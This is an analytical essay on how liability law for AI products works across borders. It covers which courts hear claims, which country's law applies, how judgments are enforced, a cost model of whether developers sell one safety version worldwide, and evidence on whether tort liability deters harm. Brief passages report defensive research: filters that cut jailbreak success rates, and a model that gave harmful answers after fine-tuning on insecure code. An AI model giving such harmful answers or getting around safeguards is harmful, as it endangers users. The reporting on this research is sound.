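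Bhopal is the best-known mass disaster case that an American court sent abroad. In December 1984 gas escaped from a pesticide plant in the Indian city and killed thousands of people. The American firm Union Carbide owned just over half of the company that ran the plant. India's government sued Union Carbide in the US, arguing that Indian courts could not cope with the case, but in 1986 a judge in New York sent it to India. Union Carbide settled there in 1989 for $470 million, about a seventh of what India had claimed. Nobody knows what an American jury would have awarded, so the gap doesn't measure what the victims lost by the move.

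Many cases end when they leave the US. The law professor David Robertson surveyed lawyers whose cases American courts had dismissed in favor of a foreign court, and reported in 1987 that fewer than 4% of the cases had reached trial abroad. Some of the others settled, often for small sums. The survey is old, but it suggests that such a dismissal can be worth nearly as much to a defendant as winning the case.

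### Which country's law the court applies

A court in one country may have to apply the law of another. EU courts follow the Rome II Regulation for most claims outside contract, and Article 5 covers harm caused by products. The UK kept almost the same rules after Brexit. They appear in *Torts/Delicts*, a chapter of the British version, and tell a court to apply the first of these laws that fits:

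1. the law of the country where the victim lived when the damage occurred, if the product was marketed there;
2. the law of the country where the victim acquired the product, if it was marketed there;
3. the law of the country where the damage occurred, if the product was marketed there.

Suppose a developer sells a companion robot in Germany but not in Morocco. A Moroccan resident buys one in Berlin, takes it home and is injured by it. A German court would apply German law rather than Moroccan law, because nobody marketed the robot in Morocco.

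The developer's head office matters in two situations. If the victim and the developer are both based in the same country, that country's law normally applies. The court also uses the law of the developer's home country if the developer could not reasonably have foreseen that its product, or one of the same type, would be marketed in the country whose law would otherwise apply. This exception might help a firm that sells diagnostic software only in South Korea if a reseller offers it to Germans without the firm's knowledge, but it won't help a developer that lets people in Germany open accounts. A court can depart from these rules if the case is manifestly more closely connected with another country.

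American courts use the choice-of-law rules of their own state. Illinois judges usually begin with the law of the place of injury, while Californian judges ask which jurisdiction has the stronger interest in applying its law. In 1974 California's supreme court refused to apply Mexico's limit on damages after a Mexican resident died in a road accident in California, reasoning that Mexico had no interest in protecting Californian defendants from claims by Mexican families. If the Tumbler Ridge cases stay in California, the families could make a similar argument against British Columbia's limits on damages, although it would be harder to make because the deaths happened in Canada.

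### Whether the victim can collect

A French judgment is enforceable throughout the EU without a new trial. Outside the EU, the main treaty is the 2019 Hague Judgments Convention, whose members enforce certain civil judgments from each other's courts. It has applied between the EU and the UK since July 2025. According to *Convention on the recognition and enforcement of foreign judgments*, a page in the Dutch government's treaty database, Verdragenbank, the other members in September 2026 were Ukraine, Uruguay, Albania, Montenegro and Andorra. Denmark is the only EU country not bound by the convention. The United States signed it in 2022 but has not ratified it.

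The 2019 Hague judgments convention covers consumer contracts, as HSF Kramer's *Hague 2019 judgments convention comes into force in UK* (2025) points out. It doesn't cover defamation or privacy, according to the law firm Stephens Scown. Someone who wins damages in London because a chatbot falsely called them a criminal therefore can't use the convention to collect in Germany.

Injury judgments are covered, but the main rule for them requires that the act that directly caused the harm took place in the country where the court sits. A developer might argue that it trained and ran the model elsewhere, so moving its servers could help it here. The judgment may still qualify on other grounds, for example if the developer had a branch in the country and the claim arose from that branch's work. The victim can also use the ordinary law of the country where the developer's assets are.

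A French or British victim must rely on state law to collect a judgment in the US. Most states, including California, have adopted a uniform act under which courts normally recognize foreign judgments for compensation. Courts can refuse if the foreign court lacked jurisdiction or the procedure was unfair. An American victim may have more trouble collecting from a European developer, at least if a jury has awarded punitive damages. In 2010 France's highest court refused to enforce a California award against a French yacht builder because the punitive part was out of proportion to the harm.

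### Someone to sue inside the EU

The PLD reduces the need to chase a foreign developer. Article 8 of the European Union's directive keeps the foreign manufacturer liable but adds other firms that the victim can sue:

| Who | When liable |
|---|---|
| Importer | If it brings a foreign manufacturer's product onto the EU market |
| Authorized representative | If the foreign manufacturer has appointed it in writing to carry out specified tasks |
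| Fulfillment provider (stores, packs or ships goods) | If there is no importer in the EU and no representative |
| Distributor | If the victim can't identify any of the above or a manufacturer in the EU, and the distributor fails to name one, or its own supplier, within a month of being asked |
| Online platform | As for a distributor, but only if consumers would reasonably think that the platform or a trader under its control was the seller |

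This list suits a toy with a built-in chatbot better than a chatbot on a website. A website chatbot doesn't pass through a warehouse, and a user who signs up directly with an American company may have no separate importer to sue. But large developers often have a European subsidiary. In February 2024 OpenAI made its Irish company the provider of ChatGPT to users in the European Economic Area, and a court could well treat such a company as the importer.

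Regulation may also give injured users someone to sue. The EU's AI Act requires most foreign developers of general-purpose models to appoint a representative in the EU to deal with regulators. The PLD's definition of a representative looks broad enough to include these appointees, which would make them strictly liable to injured users. No court has yet decided whether it does. If courts accept this reading, representatives will probably want payment for the risk or a guarantee from the developer.

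If every liable firm is insolvent or has ceased to exist, the directive allows member states to compensate the victims from a special fund but doesn't require them to set one up.

### What the terms of service can do

Developers' terms affect American users most. US courts generally enforce clauses that name the court for any dispute, or that require private arbitration and rule out class actions, as long as the user had fair notice. A federal judge in California refused to send a privacy suit against xAI to Texas because the sign-up and chat screens of its chatbot, Grok, did not display the terms conspicuously enough, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*.

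In the EU, a clause agreed before the dispute can't take away a consumer's right to sue in their home country, and British law is similar. A developer and a consumer also can't agree in advance that Californian law will govern a future injury claim. European courts can strike out compulsory arbitration clauses as unfair, and in the UK these clauses are automatically unfair for consumer claims of up to £5,000.

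Clauses that exclude liability for injury are weaker still. Like the PLD, the CPA forbids them for defective products, and British law also stops a business from excluding liability to consumers for death or injury caused by its negligence. Even in the US, courts generally won't let the seller of a new product disclaim product liability for personal injury. A developer may still use the terms to argue that the user ignored a warning.

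Terms of service also bind only the people who accept them. The children shot at Tumbler Ridge did not agree to OpenAI's terms when the shooter opened a ChatGPT account. The worst AI accidents could injure many people who never used the system, and the terms would give the developer little protection against their claims.

### A French user of an American chatbot

Suppose the Paris patient sues the American developer directly. A French court can hear the case because the developer offers its chatbot in France and the injury happened there. The court will apply French law under Article 5. French judges use a 1973 Hague treaty instead for some product claims, but it excludes claims against the firm that supplied the product to the victim, and it would have led to French law anyway.

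If the developer has an Irish subsidiary that provides the service, the patient can sue the subsidiary too and enforce the judgment in Ireland. Otherwise, the patient can look for money that the developer holds in France or that French customers owe it, and then try to enforce the judgment in California.

If the developer moves to Singapore and Iceland, the French court still has jurisdiction and applies French law. The patient may have to enforce the judgment in Singapore instead of California, which could be harder or easier. Enforcing a €20,000 judgment may not be worth the trouble in either place, so the developer's assets in Europe matter most.

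### A user where the developer has no assets

Suppose a user in Nairobi suffers the same injury, and the developer sells subscriptions in Kenya but has no office, staff or bank account there. A Kenyan court could probably hear the case and would probably apply Kenyan law. But Kenya is not a member of the Hague convention, so the user would have to ask a California court to recognize the judgment. If the award is $10,000 and the American lawyers cost $30,000, the developer can ignore the judgment. Many victims could share the legal fees, though, or the developer might pay to protect its business in Kenya.

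Even a large judgment can be hard to collect. Villagers in Ecuador sued the oil company Texaco in New York over pollution, and the American courts sent the case to Ecuador. In 2011 an Ecuadorian court ruled against Chevron, which had bought Texaco, and the award eventually stood at $9.5 billion. Chevron had almost no assets left in Ecuador, so the villagers had to try to collect in other countries. An American judge found that their lawyers had obtained the judgment by fraud, which makes the case unusual, and Canadian courts refused to let the villagers collect from Chevron's Canadian subsidiary.

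The user could sue in California from the start, as the Tumbler Ridge families did, but the developer would make the same argument for sending the case to the user's home country. If that argument succeeds, the user has to sue in a home court whose judgment is hard to enforce. Before dismissing a case, American judges often make the defendant accept the foreign court's jurisdiction, which removes one objection to the later judgment. They don't usually make the defendant deposit money.

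### Open weights in an excluded country

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, under a license that excludes certain countries. Tencent has excluded the EU, the UK and South Korea from its license for some of its Hunyuan models. Suppose a Californian developer excludes the EU, but a start-up in Lyon downloads the model anyway and builds a diet app that injures a customer.

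The customer can sue the start-up as the manufacturer of the app. The start-up's breach of its license from the developer doesn't affect the customer's claim. If the start-up has no money, the customer will want to sue the developer for supplying a defective component.

The developer's best defense under the PLD is that it never placed the model on the EU market. Giving the model away does not establish this, since free supply by a business counts too. The developer has to show that it did not supply the model for use in the EU. The license is good evidence of this, and blocking downloads from European addresses would be better. The defense would be much weaker if the developer's staff had helped European companies use the model.

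The exemption for free and open-source software is less promising. A license that excludes a region doesn't meet the usual definition of open source, and a company that publishes a model to attract paying customers may be acting commercially.

The developer might also argue that Californian law applies because it could not have foreseen that anyone would market its model in France. French judges would probably decide this under the 1973 treaty, because the customer got the app from the start-up, but the treaty has a similar exception. The argument looks weak for a popular model. The license shows that the developer didn't want the model marketed in France, but developers know that people ignore licenses. If the developer also sells its own chatbot in France, a court could treat the chatbot as a product of the same type.

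### The routes to a lenient law that remain

A developer can still come under a more lenient law, or avoid the effect of a strict one, in several ways:

- **Selling to people in lenient countries.** The law usually follows the victim, so this needs no legal maneuver and is open to every developer.
- **Staying out of strict countries.** This works if the developer really keeps its product out, but it loses the customers.
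- **Having American courts send foreign victims home.** This is most valuable when the victims' own law offers them little.
- **Selling from a distance.** A developer with no assets in a country can often ignore small judgments there.
- **Leaving the US altogether.** If a developer has neither its headquarters nor its incorporation there, most foreign victims lose the chance to sue it before an American jury. American victims can generally still sue where they were injured.
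- **Requiring arbitration.** This works mainly against American users, and not against bystanders.
- **Publishing weights with a territorial exclusion.** This may keep the developer outside the PLD, but nobody has tested it in court.

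## When one safety level for all markets is cheaper than several

Few developers will move abroad or stop selling in whole countries to escape a strict law. Most will sell in both strict and lenient countries and have to decide how safe to make the product in each. A simple model suggests that liability often does not lead them to follow the strictest rules everywhere, although firms are commonly thought to do this. That view appears in work on regulation. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) describes a global firm that complies with the strictest regime it faces and then lobbies other governments to adopt it. *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) predicts that the requirements of the EU's AI Act will spread worldwide because firms standardize in this way.

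### A developer with two markets

Suppose a developer sells a chatbot in two countries with equal numbers of users, and an accident does the same harm in either. Courts make the developer pay $16 million for an accident in the strict country and $4 million in the lenient one. These numbers are invented. Amounts below without a dollar sign are in millions of dollars a year.

Let x be the amount, in millions, that the developer spends on care for a country. The chance of an accident there is e^(-x), where e is about 2.718. With no spending on care, an accident is certain. Each million removes about 63% of the remaining risk, so the chance falls to 37% after one million, 14% after two and 5% after three.

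In each country, the developer pays x for care and expects to pay L × e^(-x) in liability, where L is the payment for an accident and e^(-x) is the chance of one. It spends on care until another dollar saves only a dollar of expected liability, which happens when L × e^(-x) = 1, or x = ln L, the natural logarithm of L. The chance of an accident is then 1 in L, and the total cost is ln L + 1.

### When the developer pays for care in each country

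The first case is strict liability, where the developer must pay for care separately in each country, such as having doctors review the chatbot's health answers. If it makes separate versions, it spends ln 16 = 2.77 on care in the strict country and ln 4 = 1.39 in the lenient one, and the accident risks are 6.25% and 25% respectively. Care and expected liability together cost 6.16, and keeping two versions adds F.

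With a single version, the developer chooses one level of care for both countries. It pays for that care twice and faces combined payments of 20, so its cost is 2x + 20 × e^(-x). The cheapest choice is x = ln 10 = 2.30, which gives a risk of 10% in each country and a total cost of 6.61. The developer therefore prefers the single version if F is more than about 0.45.

The single version cuts the risk for users in the lenient country from 25% to 10%, but users in the strict country get a less safe product than before. Across both countries, the expected number of accidents a year falls from 0.31 to 0.20.

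The single version is as safe as it would be if both countries charged 10, the average of 16 and 4. *A Solution to the Choice of Law Problem of Differing State Laws* (McCloud and Rosenberg, 2011) reached a similar result for companies that sell one product across the United States. American judges had refused to let people in many states sue together, partly because the jury would have to apply a blend of state laws that no state had enacted. McCloud and Rosenberg replied that companies already respond to the blend, because a firm with one design cares about its total liability and so picks a level of safety that usually matches no state's law.

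Larger markets count for more in this average. If three-quarters of the chatbot's users lived in the strict country, the average payment would be 13 and the risk 7.7%. A small country has little effect by itself. If every country charges 10 and then one with 2% of the users doubles its payment to 20, the average rises to 10.2 and the risk falls from 10% to 9.8%. Klerman (2012), in *Personal Jurisdiction and Product Liability*, argues that differences in liability between American states are unlikely to affect product design, because manufacturers design for a national or international market. In this model, Klerman's claim is nearly true for small states but not for large ones.

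The strict country can also increase the expected number of accidents by becoming stricter. Suppose F is 0.6, so the developer sells a single version with a 10% risk. The strict country then doubles its payment to 32. A single version would now cost 7.78, while two versions would cost 6.85 plus 0.6, so the developer switches to two. The risk falls to about 3% in the strict country but goes back up to 25% in the lenient one. The expected number of accidents across the two countries rises from 0.20 to 0.28.

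### When the developer pays for care only once

Some care costs the same however many countries benefit from it. If a developer trains its model never to recommend bromide as a substitute for salt, it pays for the training once. Its cost is then x + 20 × e^(-x), which is lowest at x = ln 20 = 3.00. The risk is 5% in both countries, lower than the strict country's law would have achieved alone, because each dollar of care now reduces the developer's liability in both.

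When the developer pays for care only once, adding any country that charges something, however little, makes the product safer. For example, a third country with a payment of 4 would lower the risk to 1 in 24, or about 4%. If the developer instead pays for care country by country, adding a lenient country to a single version makes it less safe.

Most real safeguards have some costs that the developer pays once and others that it pays again in each country. In the two-country example, if more than three-quarters of the cost of care is paid only once, the single version is safer than what a developer selling only in the strict country would provide. Below that share, selling in the lenient country too makes it less safe.

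### When the law requires a certain level of care

Now suppose that both countries use negligence, and that courts require care of 2.77 in the strict country and 1.39 in the lenient one, the same levels as in the separate versions above. Meeting each standard separately costs 4.16 plus F. A single version that meets the higher standard costs 5.55, which is 1.39 more than 4.16 because it gives users in the lenient country more care than their courts require. The developer therefore chooses the single version if F is more than 1.39.

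A safety level between the two standards would cost the developer more than meeting the higher one. If the developer fell short of the strict country's standard, it would be liable for every accident there, and even the cheapest such option would cost 6.16. The single version therefore meets the higher standard exactly, and users in the strict country are no worse off.

McCloud and Rosenberg give an example in which a compromise is cheaper than meeting the stricter standard. A firm sells one unit in each of two states. Meeting the stricter state's standard costs $175 a unit, or $350 for both. A precaution that costs $150 a unit satisfies only the more lenient state and leaves an expected liability of $30 in the other, for a total of $330. The firm chooses the cheaper precaution and accepts that it may lose in court. This can happen whenever the last improvement needed to meet a standard is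 expensive and the expected liability for falling slightly short is small. A regulator can prevent it by banning products that don't meet the standard.

| Rule | Risk with two versions (strict / lenient) | Risk with one version | Developer prefers one version if |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strict liability, care paid for in each country | 6.25% / 25% | 10% | F is above 0.45 |
| Strict liability, care paid for once | No reason to make two | 5% | Always |
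| Negligence, care paid for in each country | 6.25% / 25% | 6.25% | F is above 1.39 |

*Prices and Sanctions* (Cooter 1984) distinguishes a price, which people pay to do something permitted, from a sanction, which punishes them for doing something forbidden. Strict liability works like a price on harm, so a developer making a single version tends to set its safety near an average across countries, unless most of the cost of safety is shared. Under a minimum standard such as negligence, a single version has to meet the strictest rule, but the developer also has more reason to make two versions. If F is 1, for example, strict liability leads to a single version with a 10% risk everywhere, while under negligence the developer makes two versions and the risk in the lenient country stays at 25%.

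The PLD makes a developer pay only for defects, so it could act more like a price or more like a standard, depending on what courts count as a defect. If courts ask whether the chatbot as a whole is as safe as the public has a right to expect, a developer that reaches that level owes nothing for the accidents that still happen. The directive would then act as a standard and could raise a worldwide product to the European level. If courts instead treat each dangerous answer as a defect, the developer pays for nearly every accident. The directive would then act more like a price, and might raise a worldwide product only part of the way to the European level.

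A negligence rule can also work more like a price when developers don't know what courts will require. More care then gradually improves a developer's chances of winning, but no level of care makes it safe from lawsuits. This is probably usual for AI, since courts have decided so few cases.

### When the developer leaves

A developer should stay in a country only if its earnings there, before care and liability costs, exceed what serving the country adds to those costs. Suppose it pays for care in each country. With a single version, leaving the strict country cuts its costs from 6.61 to 2.39, a saving of 4.22. With two versions, leaving saves 3.77 plus F. The developer leaves if its earnings in the strict country are below the smaller of these savings.

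If the developer pays for care only once, leaving the strict country saves it only 1.61. A developer that earns 3 there would therefore stay if the cost were shared, but leave if it had to pay for care in each country separately. Leaving would also be worse for everyone else in the shared case, because users in the lenient country would lose the protection they had gained from the strict country's law, and their risk would rise from 5% to 25%.

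How much a firm earns in a market can affect its behavior as much as what the law requires. Bradford (2014) observes in *Exporting Standards* that an EU directive on recycling cars had little effect on American manufacturers, which sold almost no cars in the EU, while Korean and Japanese manufacturers, which sold many there, adapted.

Instead of leaving, the developer could charge more in the strict country. Klerman sees this as the natural response to differences between American states, and expects the price differences to be small. Klerman cites a 1988 estimate that product liability cost 0.33% of sales for machine tools, 2% for chemicals and over 10% for aircraft. A small surcharge might be enough to keep an AI subscription on sale in a strict country. Passing the cost on to free chatbot users is harder, so the developer might limit free access there or leave out a risky feature.

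### Bradford's conditions

Anu Bradford, the Columbia law professor who coined the term "Brussels effect", gives five conditions under which one jurisdiction's rules become a worldwide standard:

- It has a large market that firms can't afford to leave.
- Its institutions have the expertise and power to enforce rules.
- It prefers strict rules.
- It regulates things that can't easily move away, such as sales to consumers, rather than things that can, such as capital.
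- Firms gain more from following one standard everywhere than from using laxer rules where they exist.

The first four only let a jurisdiction make foreign firms comply in its own market. The last one, which Bradford calls non-divisibility, extends the rule abroad. It can have legal, technical or economic causes. When the EU blocked General Electric's $42 billion purchase of Honeywell in 2001, the deal ended worldwide, because two companies can't legally merge in one country and stay separate in another. Google had technical trouble isolating the data it collected in Europe. For many manufacturers, a second production line costs too much. By contrast, film distributors could easily sell different DVDs in different regions, and a company can pay different wages in each country.

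In the model, F measures how hard it is to divide the product. The other conditions also have rough equivalents in liability law. A large market gets more weight in the average, and the developer can't usually escape liability by moving, because the law that applies usually depends on where the victim is harmed. Enforcement depends on injured people and their lawyers instead of on officials. But even if all five conditions hold, a developer that must pay for harm may choose a single version that is less safe than the one it would choose under the strictest country's law alone. Bradford says in *The European Union in a globalised world* (2021) that the EU relies on rules set in advance, while the United States leans more on private lawsuits to deter unsafe products. The theory of the Brussels effect therefore fits the AI Act better than the PLD.

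Bradford also points out that a single version can end up stricter than any one country requires if countries are strict about different features. Liability for AI may work similarly, since a developer could owe more for a death in Chicago than in Paris, but less for a moderate injury. If it can prevent both kinds of injury through training that it pays for once, users everywhere benefit from both laws. If it has to pay for each safeguard country by country, a single version will be a compromise between the two.

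### Where in the AI system the developer makes the change

In *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, Siegmann and Anderljung (2022) argued that whether an EU rule on AI spreads depends largely on how early in development a firm has to split its product. If a rule affects the training data or the training itself, a firm that complies only in the EU needs two models and loses much of the saving from building one. If the firm can comply by changing the interface, keeping two versions costs little. For example, after European rules changed, Tesla used a software update to limit Autopilot in Europe and left its cars elsewhere as they were.

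Siegmann and Anderljung thought it would also be cheap to tell users apart, for instance by their IP address. A firm that already sold different versions would be more likely to keep doing so. A rule requiring developers to train on local data would force them to make separate models, which would stop the rule from spreading.

They were much less sure about liability. They found no evidence on whether the old Product Liability Directive had changed products outside Europe, and noted that a developer far removed from the final user may have few good ways to prevent injuries. It might instead buy insurance, raise prices or pass the risk to customers by contract. Still, they expected safety improvements prompted by liability to spread more easily if developers made them early in the system, or if most of the cost was fixed.

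Since then, developers have become better at changing a model's behavior without retraining it. In October 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of models that sort content according to a written policy included in the input. A company could apply one policy to French users and another to Americans by swapping the text. In January 2026 the social network X said it would block its Grok chatbot from producing images of real people in revealing clothing in countries where such images are illegal. So F can be very low for filters, instructions and blocked features.

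Developers may not make separate versions even when F is low, because safeguards have also become cheaper to use everywhere. In early 2025 Anthropic tested filters that screened both what users asked and what its model answered. They cut the success rate of attempts to get around the model's safeguards from 86% to about 4%, but added roughly 24% to the computing cost of running the model. A version from January 2026 added only about 1%. Where the law is lenient, a developer has a good reason to switch off filters that add 24% to its computing costs, but almost no reason to switch off filters that add 1%, unless they annoy users.

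Losing annoyed users may now be the larger cost. A filter that blocks advice to eat bromide will bother almost nobody, so a developer has little reason to turn it off in any country. But if a chatbot refuses all medical questions, the developer will lose many users to competitors in every country where it keeps that restriction. The model therefore implies that developers will extend safeguards most users never notice to more countries and limit the irritating ones to strict countries.

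Changes to the trained model itself are harder to confine. In 2025 a team led by Jan Betley trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure computer code. The model then also gave harmful answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions unrelated to code. Training a slightly different model for one country may be cheap, but the developer can't assume that only the intended behavior has changed. It would have to repeat much of its safety testing for each version, which makes F larger.

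| Safeguard | Cost of using it in another country | Cost of keeping two versions | Likely result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training the model to behave safely | Almost none, unless users dislike it | High, because each model needs its own tests | One version, possibly safer than the strictest law alone would produce |
| Filters and written instructions | A little computing, plus any users who leave | Low | One version if users barely notice, otherwise two |
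| Automated monitoring | Low once the developer has built it | Low | Usually the same everywhere |
| Review by people | Rises with the number of users | Low | More review in strict countries |
| Blocking access by country | The customers lost there | Low | The developer withholds the product or feature where the law is strict |

Monitoring has two rows in the table because some of its costs are fixed and others grow with the number of users. Siegmann and Anderljung treat monitoring after release as mostly a fixed cost, but also cite a 2021 report that Facebook had between 15,000 and 35,000 people moderating content. A developer that relies on human reviewers has to hire more of them as it adds users. If AI systems take over this work, more of the cost will be shared across markets, and strict liability in one country will do more to protect users elsewhere.

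### What the model leaves out

The model treats sales as fixed. Siegmann and Anderljung compare profits instead of costs, which accounts for foreign customers who prefer a product that meets EU rules, or who dislike its loss of features. If a few large firms dominate and all of them adopt the safer version, none loses customers to a less careful rival. *Strict Liability versus Negligence* (Shavell, 1980) considers both how much of a risky activity people do and how carefully they do it. A developer could respond to liability by offering less medical advice in a strict country, even if each answer is as safe as before. The model also assumes that the firm can afford the damages, which many start-ups could not.

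Reputation gives developers another reason to sell a single version. Bradford argues that some firms can't risk letting consumers elsewhere think they get less protection than Europeans do. Siegmann and Anderljung mention that Nestlé drew criticism for selling more hazardous products in some developing countries. They suggest that AI companies are especially exposed to such criticism because the press scrutinizes them and their own staff sometimes protest. This pressure is weaker when nobody can see the difference between versions. For example, users can't tell how often a filter would have stopped a dangerous answer, though they can easily notice a missing feature.

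Another omission is that a safer version in one country can serve as evidence in another. In many American states, a person claiming a design defect has to show that the maker could reasonably have used a safer design. If the developer already sells a safer version in France, the Chicago patient has a good example to show the jury. American federal courts generally don't let plaintiffs prove a defect by citing improvements the company made after the injury, but this rule doesn't exclude a safer version it was already selling.

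The evidence problem could easily change the developer's choice. In the earlier case of strict liability with care paid for in each country, suppose that maintaining two versions costs nothing extra, so F is zero. Without the evidence problem, the developer makes two versions. But if juries in the lenient country award more because a safer version exists abroad, and the expected payment there rises from 4 to anything above 6.25, the single version becomes cheaper.

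The same worry could lead a developer to separate its products further. Siegmann and Anderljung point out that if a firm's European safety checks reveal a fault, American courts may conclude that the firm had good reason to expect the same fault in its American product. They think most firms would then feel pressure to fix the problem everywhere, but some might separate their products and safety teams so that the European team's findings apply as little as possible to the version sold in America.

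## Whether liability changes how safe products are

The model in the previous section depends on developers taking more care when they expect to pay more in damages. If they don't, a strict French law won't make a chatbot safer in France or in the United States. Researchers have tested whether liability makes people more careful since the early 1980s, mostly by studying American doctors and drivers, and the evidence is weaker than the theory would suggest.

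In *Does Tort Deter?* (2021), van Rooij and Brownlee brought together existing reviews of this research. In six of seven areas of law, including medical malpractice, car accidents and defective products, they could not tell whether liability prevents harm. The evidence on products was especially thin, coming from a 1992 review that covered only two product studies.

The exception was the liability of company directors to shareholders. Several studies found that directors with insurance against shareholders' claims took bigger risks, for example by overpaying for other companies. This fits the theory, since insurance leaves directors with less to lose. But directors who already plan to take risks may also buy more insurance, which could explain some of the link.

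Some places have adopted no-fault car insurance, under which victims claim from an insurer and careless drivers largely stop being liable. Six studies found that fatal accidents then rose by 2% to 15%, while five found no effect. Drivers already have a strong reason to avoid crashes, because they can die in them. A developer's staff don't get hurt when its chatbot gives bad advice, so liability could matter more to developers than to drivers.

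### Doctors and damage caps

Many American states have capped what juries can award for pain and suffering. These caps cut the average malpractice payment by 15%, or $42,980, in a national sample of claims from 1985 to 2010, according to HealthDay's *Noneconomic damages caps cut malpractice payments by 15 percent* (2014). If liability makes doctors careful, patients should suffer more avoidable injuries after a state adopts a cap.

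In *First Do No Harm?* (2006), Currie and MacLeod tested this on a 10% sample of births between 1989 and 2001 in states that had changed their laws. Caps on damages for pain and suffering raised preventable complications by 6%. They had no effect on complications that doctors can rarely prevent, such as a breech birth, which suggests that doctors' behavior had changed. Caps also led to about 5% more cesarean sections, which pay doctors roughly twice as much as normal deliveries. The newborns' health scores stayed the same.

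The 6% estimate becomes much less certain if Pennsylvania, Illinois or Texas is left out. Van Rooij and Brownlee list it as a fall in complications, but Currie and MacLeod found a rise.

Currie and MacLeod's firmer result concerns how defendants share the damages. Traditionally, a patient could collect all the damages from any one defendant, often the hospital because it had the most money. Some states limited this to defendants with at least half of the fault, and preventable complications fell by 13%. Currie and MacLeod attribute this to doctors taking more care when their liability depends more on their own mistakes.

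A possible argument against the PLD's rule on shared liability is that a deployer with no money has little reason to be careful if the developer will end up paying for everything. But the developer then has a reason to choose its customers more carefully.

Doctors respond to liability even though most have insurance and their premiums usually depend on their specialty and area, not on their own record. Insurance doesn't cover the stress and lost time of a lawsuit, or the damage to a doctor's reputation. Any malpractice payment made for a doctor also goes on a national register that hospitals can search.

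*The deterrent effect of tort law* (Zabinski and Black, 2022) found that preventable injuries in hospitals rose after states capped malpractice damages. According to law professor Nora Freeman Engstrom's review in Jotwell, an earlier version of the study compared five states that adopted caps between 2003 and 2005 with 26 that did not. Preventable injuries rose by 10% to 15% in the states with new caps, but deaths did not rise. The study's main weaknesses are that it relies on hospital billing records, which miss many injuries, and that other changes in those five states may explain the rise.

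It is surprising that insured doctors would respond almost as strongly as the firm in the previous section's model, where a 15% cut in the payment for an accident raises the risk by about 18%. That firm pays for every accident itself, whereas doctors have insurance and only 2% to 3% of patients injured by negligence make a claim. About half of those who claim receive any money, according to figures that van Rooij and Brownlee cite. Besides reducing payments, caps may discourage lawyers from taking cases, so doctors' expected liability probably fell by more than 15%, but it is still hard to see why their response would be so strong.

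Most other studies have found smaller effects or none. Courtemanche and Garuccio (2026), in *How Does Tort Reform Affect Health Care Delivery?*, reviewed over 100 pieces of evidence and concluded that caps have generally not harmed patients. The Kentucky Hospital Association, whose members have an interest in lower damages, funded their work, but earlier reviewers reached similar conclusions. Courtemanche and Garuccio also warn that a finding of no effect may only mean the data were too imprecise to detect one.

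Courtemanche and Garuccio cover research by Frakes and Gruber on a more extreme case than a cap. Doctors who treat active-duty patients on American military bases are immune from malpractice suits. They provide less intensive hospital care to these patients, but Frakes and Gruber found no effect on various measures of birth outcomes. The results on reforms to how fault is divided are more consistent with deterrence. For maternity care, Courtemanche and Garuccio count six results in which patients did better after these reforms, three with no detectable effect and none in which patients did worse.

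The standard of care that courts require of doctors may affect quality more than the damages they award. In *Does Medical Malpractice Law Improve Health Care Quality?*, Frakes and Jena used damage caps and similar reforms to estimate that American malpractice liability improves care modestly at most. But when the law required a higher standard of care, complications fell in areas where care had been poor, according to Courtemanche and Garuccio's summary of Frakes and Jena's work. If AI developers respond the same way, a ruling that a careful developer would have run a particular safety test could change their behavior more than a large increase in damages.

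### Small aircraft

A 1994 US law offers a test closer to product liability. By the early 1990s, makers of small planes were facing lawsuits over aircraft they had built decades earlier, and their annual sales had fallen from about 18,000 planes in 1978 to fewer than 1,000. Congress responded by barring most claims against manufacturers over planes with fewer than 20 seats that were more than 18 years old.

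Helland and Tabarrok (2008), in *Product Liability and Moral Hazard*, followed a sample of 20,000 aircraft from 1982 to 2003. Accidents fell by about 11% once owners and pilots could no longer sue the manufacturer. In *Aviation, Liability Law, and Moral Hazard* (Marginal Revolution, 2013), Tabarrok gives a figure of 13.6% for the version of the paper published in 2012.

The pilots and owners had become more careful, while the manufacturers could do little to change planes they had built at least 18 years earlier. The result therefore doesn't show that liability had made planes more dangerous. Pilots and owners cut their night flying, which is riskier, by about two-thirds, retired some planes sooner, and were more likely to wear seat belts and file flight plans. Economists use the term moral hazard for the tendency to take less care when someone else will pay for the harm.

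Helland and Tabarrok checked their result in several ways. Accidents fell similarly when planes reached the 18-year threshold after 1994. When they pretended that Congress had passed the law in 1987, they found no such fall. A comparison of 17-year-old and 19-year-old planes also suggested a fall, but the difference was not statistically significant. The night-flying figures are weaker evidence because they cover only about two years after the law and describe groups of planes rather than individual ones.

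The study doesn't show how manufacturers respond to liability. They remained liable for new planes for 18 years, so the law gave them little reason to change their designs.

Moral hazard is probably less important for ordinary chatbot users than for pilots, since few people who ask a chatbot about salt will first check whether they could sue its developer. It may matter more for deployers. A clinic that expects the developer to pay for a model's mistakes has less reason to have a doctor check the model's answers. Bystanders, such as the victims of a cyberattack carried out with an AI agent, often can't take any precautions.

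Rubin and Shepherd found a larger effect in the same direction. They studied accidental deaths, excluding those in motor vehicles, after American states changed their liability laws between 1981 and 2000. They associate these changes, taken together, with about 24,000 fewer deaths. They suggest that lower liability costs could make medicines and safety equipment cheaper, and that people may take more care when they can't sue. But the states that changed their laws may also have become safer for other reasons.

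Comparing states is also a poor way to test whether liability changes product design. A liability reform in Texas can change how doctors there work but, as Klerman argued, it will hardly affect a product designed for the whole country. Researchers who compared product safety across states could therefore find no effect even if manufacturers responded strongly to their total liability. Comparisons between two countries where a developer sells the same model will have the same problem.

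### Research and new products

Liability can also affect which products companies develop and sell. According to Helland and Tabarrok, the aircraft makers Cessna and Beech stopped making small planes because of liability and started again soon after the 1994 law. In the meantime, pilots had fewer new planes and kept flying old ones. If newer planes were safer, heavy liability may have made flying more dangerous even if it encouraged manufacturers to design better planes.

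Moderate liability may encourage research. In *Product Liability, Research and Development, and Innovation*, Viscusi and Moore (1993) studied American manufacturers in the early 1980s. At the sample's average liability costs, liability raised the ratio of research spending to the size of the firm's business by 15%. At very high levels, it reduced innovation. Liability was more strongly linked to research on products than on production methods, as one would expect if firms were redesigning products to avoid lawsuits. But more research doesn't necessarily make products safer, and innovative firms may attract more lawsuits in the first place.

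Lawsuits can also affect a defendant's competitors. *Product Liability Litigation and Innovation* (Galasso and Luo, 2026) combined data on lawsuits and product launches for leading medical device companies. After lawsuits over one category of device, the defendants and other firms in that category became less likely to introduce new products. The decline did not spread to other categories, and the firms did not patent less.

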